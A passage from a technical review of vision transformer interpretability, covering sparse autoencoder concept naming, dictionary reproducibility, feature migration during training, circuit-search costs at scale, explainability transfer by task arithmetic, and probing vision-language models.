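3. Give a language model (Gemma) the captions and activations for five of the images, and ask it what the feature responds to.
4. Give it the captions of the other five images and of five random ones, and have it predict the activation in each square from the name it chose.
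5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

A good name should allow good predictions, so the correlation serves as a score for how well a person could understand the feature. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the score fell to about zero, which shows that the predictions depend on what is in the squares.

As a check on whether people would agree, 16 participants did the same task for two features, which Gemma had named "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, Gemma's and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Gemma predicted the activations better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. The test covered only two features, both easy to put into words, so it is limited evidence that the score can be trusted for the others.

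Chiaburu and colleagues then compared three types of SAE on three image models and three datasets. "Vanilla" uses the penalty on activity described above, TopK keeps a fixed number of features, and MP (matching pursuit) selects features one after another. The table shows the published figures averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. "Overlap" is the similarity between the two most similar entries. The image score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other.

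| SAE | Features active | Variance explained | Overlap | Image score | Naming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 96% | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 94% | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| MP | 0.8% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three SAE types reconstruct the activity well, so good reconstruction is little guide to whether people can understand the features. MP ranks first on the naming score and last on the image score, though both were designed to measure understanding. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough, and that even if an SAE achieves a sparse dictionary of nearly independent directions, the dictionary need not match human concepts. They also point out that the sparsest SAEs had the most similar dictionary entries, the opposite of what one would expect under the linear hypothesis. This finding rests on less data than one might assume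 from 27 configurations, because the share of active features takes only about three values, one for each SAE type.

The vanilla SAEs' overlap is identical to four decimal places across all three datasets and two different image models, as one would expect if their dictionary entries had barely moved from their random starting values. If so, SAEs with essentially random dictionaries earned a higher naming score than the trained TopK SAEs. The vanilla SAEs' encoders may still have learned something useful, but a comparison with deliberately random dictionaries is needed before 0.26 can count as evidence of meaningful concepts.

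The names also depend on the models that produce them. For the same SAE, the naming score ranged from 0.20 with the smallest version of Gemma to 0.35 with a larger one. The captioner was instructed to describe textures, shapes and colours, and the resulting names consisted mostly of generic words. Chiaburu and colleagues accept that a low score may reflect a weak captioner rather than an obscure feature.

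A wrong name can also score highly. For the "Elsewhere" concept for rabbits, the most active squares show grass, so the captions will mention grass and the language model will name the feature "grass". The prediction step will probably confirm this wrong name, because the other top images also show rabbits on grass and most random images contain no grass. Images of grass without a rabbit would expose the mistake, but the procedure includes them only by chance. Position and object boundaries would also be hard to name from captions of isolated squares.

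### Would a second dictionary agree?

If the concepts belong to DINOv2, retraining the SAE from another random start should produce the same ones. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary SAEs often fail this requirement, so they restricted the dictionary entries to averages of real tokens. They cite earlier work as evidence that this restriction makes dictionaries reproducible. The 88% reconstruction figure is not evidence of reproducibility, because two different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activity equally well.

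Tokens might come in four kinds: brown rabbits, white rabbits, brown foxes and white foxes. One training run might learn "rabbit", "fox", "brown" and "white", and use two entries for each token. Another might learn the four combinations and use one entry for each. Both reconstruct every token perfectly, but they have no concepts in common.

Researchers usually compare two dictionaries by matching each entry with the most similar entry in the other and averaging the similarities. If the four basic directions are perpendicular, each entry in this example has a similarity of 0.71 to its best match, because "brown rabbit" lies halfway between "brown" and "rabbit". The average similarity can therefore be 0.71 even when every entry has changed meaning.

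The similarity between runs also has to be compared with the right chance level. Among 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given entry would have a similarity of about 0.15. That standard is too low for the DINOv2 dictionary, because two sets of averages taken from the same tokens will resemble each other even if neither captures anything meaningful. The right comparison is with randomly chosen averages. A convincing test would show how many of the 32,000 entries have a near-identical match in a second run, and whether the "Elsewhere" and boundary concepts are among them.

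### When concepts form, and whether they move

Disagreement between dictionaries is a particular problem when following concepts through training, because the network changes too. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (August 2026) tried to do this in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained a ViT-Tiny on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and fitted SAEs with 960 features to the CLS token at each layer and checkpoint they examined.

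To find a feature at another layer or epoch, they compared its activations over the 50,000 validation images with activations obtained there in two ways. The first applies the original SAE to the activity there, which fails if the network represents the feature in a different direction. The second takes the best match in an SAE trained separately on that activity, which fails if the new SAE has not learned the feature. They kept the higher of the two similarities and mapped it across layers and epochs. They counted a feature as migrating if its centre on this map moved by more than one layer.

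Most of the movement of features between layers happened early in training and went towards earlier layers. Where migration was strongest, features moved about 2.5 layers on average. Movement towards deeper layers was rare and never involved more than about 4% of the features from any one layer and epoch. Features in the deep layers settled first. Those in the early layers remained less settled, although many could be detected for much of training.

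The features also became more specific. Järve and colleagues labelled a feature class-specific if its second-strongest class activated it less than half as much as its strongest. This test avoids the captioning problem. In the samples they analysed, the share of class-specific features rose from 8% at epoch 1 to 27% at epoch 100 and 33% at epoch 300. Most of the others had no simple label. Class-specific features were not clearly more or less likely to move than other features.

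One possible interpretation is that the network first learns to compute a useful property in its late layers and then learns to make it available to the CLS token in earlier layers. The method may overstate how orderly this is. Almost any feature will have a partial match among 960 candidates. The cut-off for following a feature is half of its own second-highest similarity, so even a feature with only weak matches gets a path on the map. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer at the same checkpoint would show how much apparent movement arises when the network has not changed.

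The results also don't answer Joseph's question about phase transitions. The maps show features settling over many epochs, but a sudden change within a single epoch would fall between two checkpoints. Järve and colleagues trained only one small supervised model on each of two datasets, and they suggest repeating the work with other random seeds and training methods.

Their maps contain none of the concepts in the patch tokens because they studied only the CLS token, but the same procedure works on patch tokens. Applying it to DINOv2 during training could show whether boundary concepts form before "Elsewhere" concepts. One would expect that order if the network has to separate an object from its background before it can mark everything else as not the object.

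## Explaining larger models

Järve and colleagues followed features through training in a ViT-Tiny with about 6 million parameters, while the largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion. To explain a model of that size, researchers need enough computing power for the analysis. They also need to know whether findings from small models still hold, and whether people can make sense of the larger model's parts. These problems are largely independent. For instance, a heat map takes little computation even for a huge model, while a circuit could be feasible to compute but too large for people to understand.

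### The price of a circuit search

*Seeing Through Circuits* applied Vi-CD, which tests connections one at a time, only to Base-size models, and names computational cost as a practical limitation. For a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the number of connections in its graph is

$$N = (L+1)\big((H+1)L+1\big)$$

This gives 2,041 connections for ViT-B and 41,041 for ViT-g, the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers of 24 heads. The ViT-L/16 in *Growing to See* (2026), with 24 layers of 16 heads, falls between them.

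Each test also takes more computation in a larger model, because the images must pass through the network again after every replacement. The computation for one image grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. ViT-g has about 13 times as many parameters as ViT-B and processes 257 tokens instead of 197. The table lists the estimated computation relative to ViT-B.

| Model | Connections | Cost of one test | Cost of the whole search |
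|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 2,041 | 1 | 1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 10,225 | 3.5 | 18 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 41,041 | 17 | 340 |

Vi-CD tests every connection at least once on 128 images, which means about 5.3 million passes through the network for one class in ViT-g. This would take about eight hours on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, compared with a minute and a half for ViT-B. Real searches would use the hardware less efficiently, but finding a circuit for one class is feasible. All 1,000 ImageNet classes would take the same processor about 11 months. Repeating each search 20 times, as the Vi-CD researchers did to check stability, would take almost 19 years.

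Larger models also need more memory, because Vi-CD stores what every component adds to every token. At two bytes per number, the 128 inpainted images alone take up about 6 GB in ViT-B and 100 GB in ViT-g. Researchers could process the images in smaller batches, though this would slow the search.

The result might also be hard to read. If a circuit in ViT-g needed a tenth of the graph's connections, it would have about 4,100. Nobody knows whether this share stays the same in larger models, which could use a smaller fraction of their parts for each class. The graph is also coarse, because all the heads in a layer share one input. With separate query, key and value inputs for each head, it would have 1.4 million connections.

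Gradient approximations such as EAP-IG avoid most of the computation, because the amount they need grows with the size of the model but hardly with the number of connections. The results for ViT-B suggest that using EAP-IG to discard connections before running Vi-CD would save little, because EAP-IG needed about ten times as many connections as Vi-CD for similar accuracy. If Vi-CD's circuit holds 5% of the connections, EAP-IG would have to keep about half of them, which would only halve the search. Correcting the noise in the gradients might improve this screening, and would be worth testing on ViT-B before anyone attempts ViT-g.

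### Heat maps and image size

For methods that use the attention matrices, image size can matter more than model size, because each matrix has an entry for every pair of tokens. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of patches and multiplies the number of attention weights by almost 16.

| Image side in pixels | Tokens in ViT-g/14 | Attention weights, all layers |
|---|---|---|
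| 224 | 257 | 63 million |
| 448 | 1,025 | 1.0 billion |
| 896 | 4,097 | 16 billion |

The weights for the largest image take up 32 GB at two bytes each, and GAE also needs a gradient for every weight. Rollout needs less memory because it can average the heads of one layer and discard the originals before moving to the next.

Methods that mask parts of the image don't need the matrices, but they run the model many times. Buratti and colleagues contrast them with gradient methods, which typically need a single backward pass. Even so, if the 1,000 billion operations that the masking method MUTEX used on ViT-Base grew 17-fold for ViT-g, the processor assumed above would finish a heat map in about 0.2 seconds. Computing time becomes a problem only when someone wants an explanation for every prediction of a heavily used system.

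### Explainers trained once and reused

Kernel SHAP, a version of the SHAP method, hides random sets of patches, records how the class score changes, and estimates each patch's share from the results. This can take hundreds of passes per image. An alternative is to pay for many such maps once and train a network to predict them. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, go a step further and copy the ability to explain from one model to another by adding and subtracting parameters. Their method has four steps:

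1. Fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet labels.
2. Fine-tune a second copy of CLIP on the same labels and also on Kernel SHAP maps. This copy compares every patch token, and not only the CLS token, with the text embeddings of the class names, and training pushes the patch scores towards the SHAP map.
3. Subtract the first model's parameters from the second's. The researchers call the difference the explainability vector.
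4. Add 0.7 times this vector to a CLIP model that someone has fine-tuned for another task, such as recognising traffic signs.

The new parameters are therefore

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + 0.7\,(\theta_{\text{labels+maps}} - \theta_{\text{labels}})$$

The edited model outputs a class and a heat map in one pass, and the transfer needs no SHAP maps for traffic signs. For a ViT-B/32, the prediction and map together take about 0.39 milliseconds, compared with 257 milliseconds for Kernel SHAP with 500 masks. This comparison is approximate because the two timings used different batch sizes. A separately trained explainer takes 0.8 milliseconds. The preparation took an estimated 100 processor-hours, including 91 for the ImageNet SHAP maps. By the researchers' calculation, the time saved over Kernel SHAP makes up for this after 1.41 million explanations.

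They tested the vector on ten datasets and compared it with control vectors. In the table, "rank correlation" measures agreement with Kernel SHAP maps for the target task. "Same top patch" is the share of images for which both maps rank the same patch highest, out of 49.

| Vector added | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Same top patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | −0.147 | 0.9% |
| Random, equally long | 90.9% | −0.144 | 1.0% |
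| Explainability vector | 91.1% | 0.204 | 13.2% |
| Vector from shuffled maps | 90.9% | 0.190 | 7.9% |

The first row shows that without the vector, the patches most similar to the class name tend to be the least important according to SHAP. This would make sense if the network spreads information about the object into the background, as Shi and colleagues proposed.

The last row is the most important control. For this vector, the researchers assigned each SHAP map to the wrong image before training, so the model could learn little more than what an average map looks like. The control still achieved 96% of the improvement in rank correlation and 57% of the improvement in the top patch. Most of the gain in ranking therefore doesn't depend on the particular image. Yoshikawa and colleagues acknowledge that the vector partly carries such a general prior.

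The reference SHAP maps are also noisy. For the top ten patches, a second run of Kernel SHAP on the same model had an overlap of 0.211 with the first run, while the edited model's maps had an overlap of 0.279 with it. This noise helps explain the low scores in the table, but a fixed average map would benefit from noisy references in the same way.

A masking test gives better support. The researchers hid patches in order of importance and measured the edited model's confidence. The model's own maps did at least as well as Kernel SHAP in 36 of 40 comparisons and beat random maps in all 40. The test did not include the maps from the shuffled training. Since many of the target images show one centred object, a fixed map that favours the centre would be a stricter comparison than a random one.

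The obstacle for larger models is that each new size needs a new vector. A vector can be reused across tasks, but it can be added only to a model with the same layout of parameters, and the researchers use models fine-tuned from the same CLIP checkpoint. Scaling the 91 hours by parameters and tokens gives an estimate of about 6,000 processor-hours to make SHAP maps for a network the size of ViT-g. For a ViT-L/14, Yoshikawa and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps instead. The vector closed 97% of the gap in rank correlation between an unedited model and one trained on maps for the target task, compared with 89% for the ViT-B/32. These results don't show that the method improves with size, because the source of the maps and the number of patches also changed.

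### Do findings from small models hold for large ones?

Most detailed accounts of how vision transformers work come from models far smaller than the largest DINOv3. The table lists the largest vision transformer in each of several main studies, with its approximate size.

| Study | Subject | Largest model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | Messages between patches | ViT-Tiny | 6 million |
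| Järve and colleagues | Features during training | ViT-Tiny | 6 million |
| *Seeing Through Circuits* | Connections | ViT-B | 86 million |
| Fel and colleagues | Dictionary of concepts | DINOv2 Base | 86 million |
| Zhou and colleagues | Depth information | ViT-L | 300 million |
| Darcet and colleagues | Outlier tokens | DINOv2 ViT-g | 1.1 billion |
| Hufe and colleagues | Heads that read text | OpenCLIP ViT-G | Over 1 billion |

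Studies that explain the mechanism in more detail tend to use smaller models. Hufe and colleagues' method is an exception because it only ranks heads and switches them off. DINOv3's largest model has about 78 times as many parameters as ViT-B.

Few studies repeat the same analysis at several model sizes, and their results differ by size. Outlier tokens appear in the larger DINOv2 models but not in the smallest. The reading heads that Hufe and colleagues identified accounted for most of the recoverable accuracy loss in ViT-B, but only about two thirds in ViT-G.

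In three vision transformers of different sizes, depth predictions were most accurate before the last layer, but the peak came later in the largest model. In Sanghavi's supervised ViT-B, probes for distance were most accurate around the middle of the network, and Zhou and colleagues found a similar peak in the Large version of DINOv2. Siméoni and colleagues tested every layer of the 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 on several tasks. Performance on depth estimation, tracking and matching points between views of an object peaked around layer 32 of 40, while classification and segmentation kept improving in later layers. A researcher who chose the middle layer of DINOv3 based on the ViT-B results would therefore miss the peak, although intermediate layers were only slightly better than the last one.

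Yoshikawa and colleagues tried to predict when their vector will work by fitting a regression to six measurements from inside the models. They then tested the regression on held-out datasets. The correlation between predicted and actual success depended on the measure and the model.

| Measure of success | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the map | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Same top patch | 0.33 | 0.82 |
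| Overlap of the top ten patches | 0.85 | −0.03 |

With only ten datasets per model, some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers also defined success differently for the larger model, as a share of the best achievable improvement. But a regression that had seemed to work for the top ten patches on ViT-B/32 was useless for them on ViT-L/14, and testing only the smaller model would not have revealed this.

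None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. DINOv3 differs from a supervised ViT-B in data and training objective as well as size. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026), which studies which layers can be removed from a model, covers five models, including ViT-Base and DINOv2's ViT-g, but these differ in training too. It also includes a smaller DINOv3 that was distilled from a larger one, meaning it was trained to reproduce the larger model's output. A distilled model may not be a reliable stand-in for its teacher, because it can match the teacher's output while computing it differently.

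A cleaner comparison might use models that grow during training. *Growing to See* inserts new layers into a network partway through pretraining to save computation. Researchers could save the network just before and after an insertion and run the same circuit search on both versions. The data, the objective and most of the parameters would be the same in both, so a change in the circuit would most likely come from the added depth or the training that followed.

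### Are larger models harder to interpret?

A larger model could be easier to understand. With more neurons, each could respond to one feature instead of several unrelated ones. Models trained on more data also make errors more like people's, which might mean they rely on features people recognise. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested these expectations with more than 1,900 paid participants.

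The researchers chose nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million), and picked 84 units at random from each. A unit was a channel in a convolutional network or a neuron in an MLP block of a vision transformer. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it least. They then had to decide which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

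With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. If they always answered correctly when they recognised the pattern and guessed otherwise, they recognised it in about 60% of trials. Neither more parameters nor more training data raised the score. ViT and ConvNeXt scored lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old by then. The researchers suggest that modern models may have become less interpretable, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because most differences between models were not statistically significant.

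The test included a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and a CLIP ViT-B trained on 400 million image–text pairs, a comparison close to the one Joseph proposed a year later. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference between any of the models. This is evidence against the intuition that captions make a model easier to interpret, at least for single neurons.

The 80% probably overstates how well people understood the units. The two new images were those that activated the unit most and least, so participants only had to tell the extremes apart. When the researchers used less extreme images, performance fell sharply. A person might recognise that a unit responds to dogs without being able to say which of two dogs it responds to more.

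The study is now dated as evidence about scale. The largest DINOv3 has about 75 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and most of the study's models that differ in size also differ in architecture. The study also tested single units, whereas researchers now usually study features from sparse autoencoders. If a large model spreads each feature over many units, its units could be hard to interpret even if its features are not.

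The researchers released their 130,000 responses so that others could develop automatic measures, since human tests are too slow to cover complete models. They collected about 170 responses per unit. At that rate, Fel and colleagues' dictionary of 32,000 concepts would require 5.4 million responses. Chiaburu and colleagues' naming score could replace most of the human tests, but they checked its agreement with people on only two features.

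Comparing models takes far less effort than covering every feature, because a random sample of features is enough. One could train sparse autoencoders on several sizes of DINOv2, draw 84 features from each and give participants the same task, so the number of responses would not grow with the size of the model. The autoencoders would have to reconstruct the activity equally well at every size. Otherwise, the largest model's features might seem clear only because its autoencoder leaves out whatever is hard to describe.

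### Vision transformers inside vision-language models

In systems that answer questions about pictures, the vision transformer is the first part. A small network called the projector converts the vision transformer's patch tokens into inputs for a language model, which processes them together with the question. A wrong answer can come from the vision transformer or from the components after it.

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of a vision-language model improves during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four tasks, including FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. After training, the model was up to 11 points more accurate on questions about single images, such as how many holes there are.

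They then trained probes to answer the same questions from the output of the vision transformer and from two layers of the language model. The table shows probe accuracy in percent.

| Source of the activity | FrozenLake | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, throughout training | 66–69 | 21–24 |
| Language model layer 17, before → highest reported | 81 → 93 | 48 → 64 |
| Last layer of the language model, before → highest reported | 81 → 86 | 46 → 61 |

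Zhang and colleagues conclude that training improved how the language model uses visual information, not the perception itself. However, even before training, the probes did better on the language model than on the vision transformer, although the language model receives the picture only through the vision transformer. The patch tokens must already have contained the extra information in a form that the probe could not read. A flat probe score for the vision transformer therefore doesn't show how much it perceives, and the researchers note that its representations may have changed without affecting the probe.

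The attention weights point the same way, but the change is small. Before training, an image token received about a third of the attention of an average token, and a text token about eight times as much as an image token. By the end, the attention to image tokens had risen by 5%. To test whether this matters, Zhang and colleagues took the untrained model and added a constant $b$ to the attention scores of image tokens in the later layers. If image tokens receive a share $s$ of a head's attention, the new share is

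$$s' = \frac{s\,e^{b}}{s\,e^{b} + 1 - s}$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$, the share rises to 0.41. This change alone, without any training, restored part of the improvement on the questions, which shows that the patch tokens contained useful information that the language model had underused. Zhang and colleagues searched for the values of $b$ that worked best, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning works mainly in this way.

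They relate their findings to another study from 2026, led by Liu, which described such models as "seeing but not believing". The models can pick up the relevant visual evidence internally and still fail to use it fully when they answer. A heat map could then highlight the right region even when the answer is wrong. Someone who checked the map against the object's position would conclude that the model had understood the picture and look for the fault in the wrong place.

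An explanation of the vision transformer alone can therefore show what information the language model had available, but not what it used. If the patch tokens contain no trace of a hole in the ice, the language model can't count it, but its answer may still be wrong even if they do. Repairing only the vision transformer is similarly limited, as switching off the heads that read text helped these larger models far less than it helped CLIP.

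Activation patching could trace the failure across both parts. A researcher could take two pictures of the same grid, one with an extra hole, and copy the patch tokens at the hole's position from one run into the other just before the projector. If the answer doesn't change, repeating the copy at successive layers of the language model would show where the information stops having an effect. The language model in this system has about 36 layers, three times as many as a ViT-B, so a connection-by-connection search through both networks would take far more computation than one through the vision transformer.
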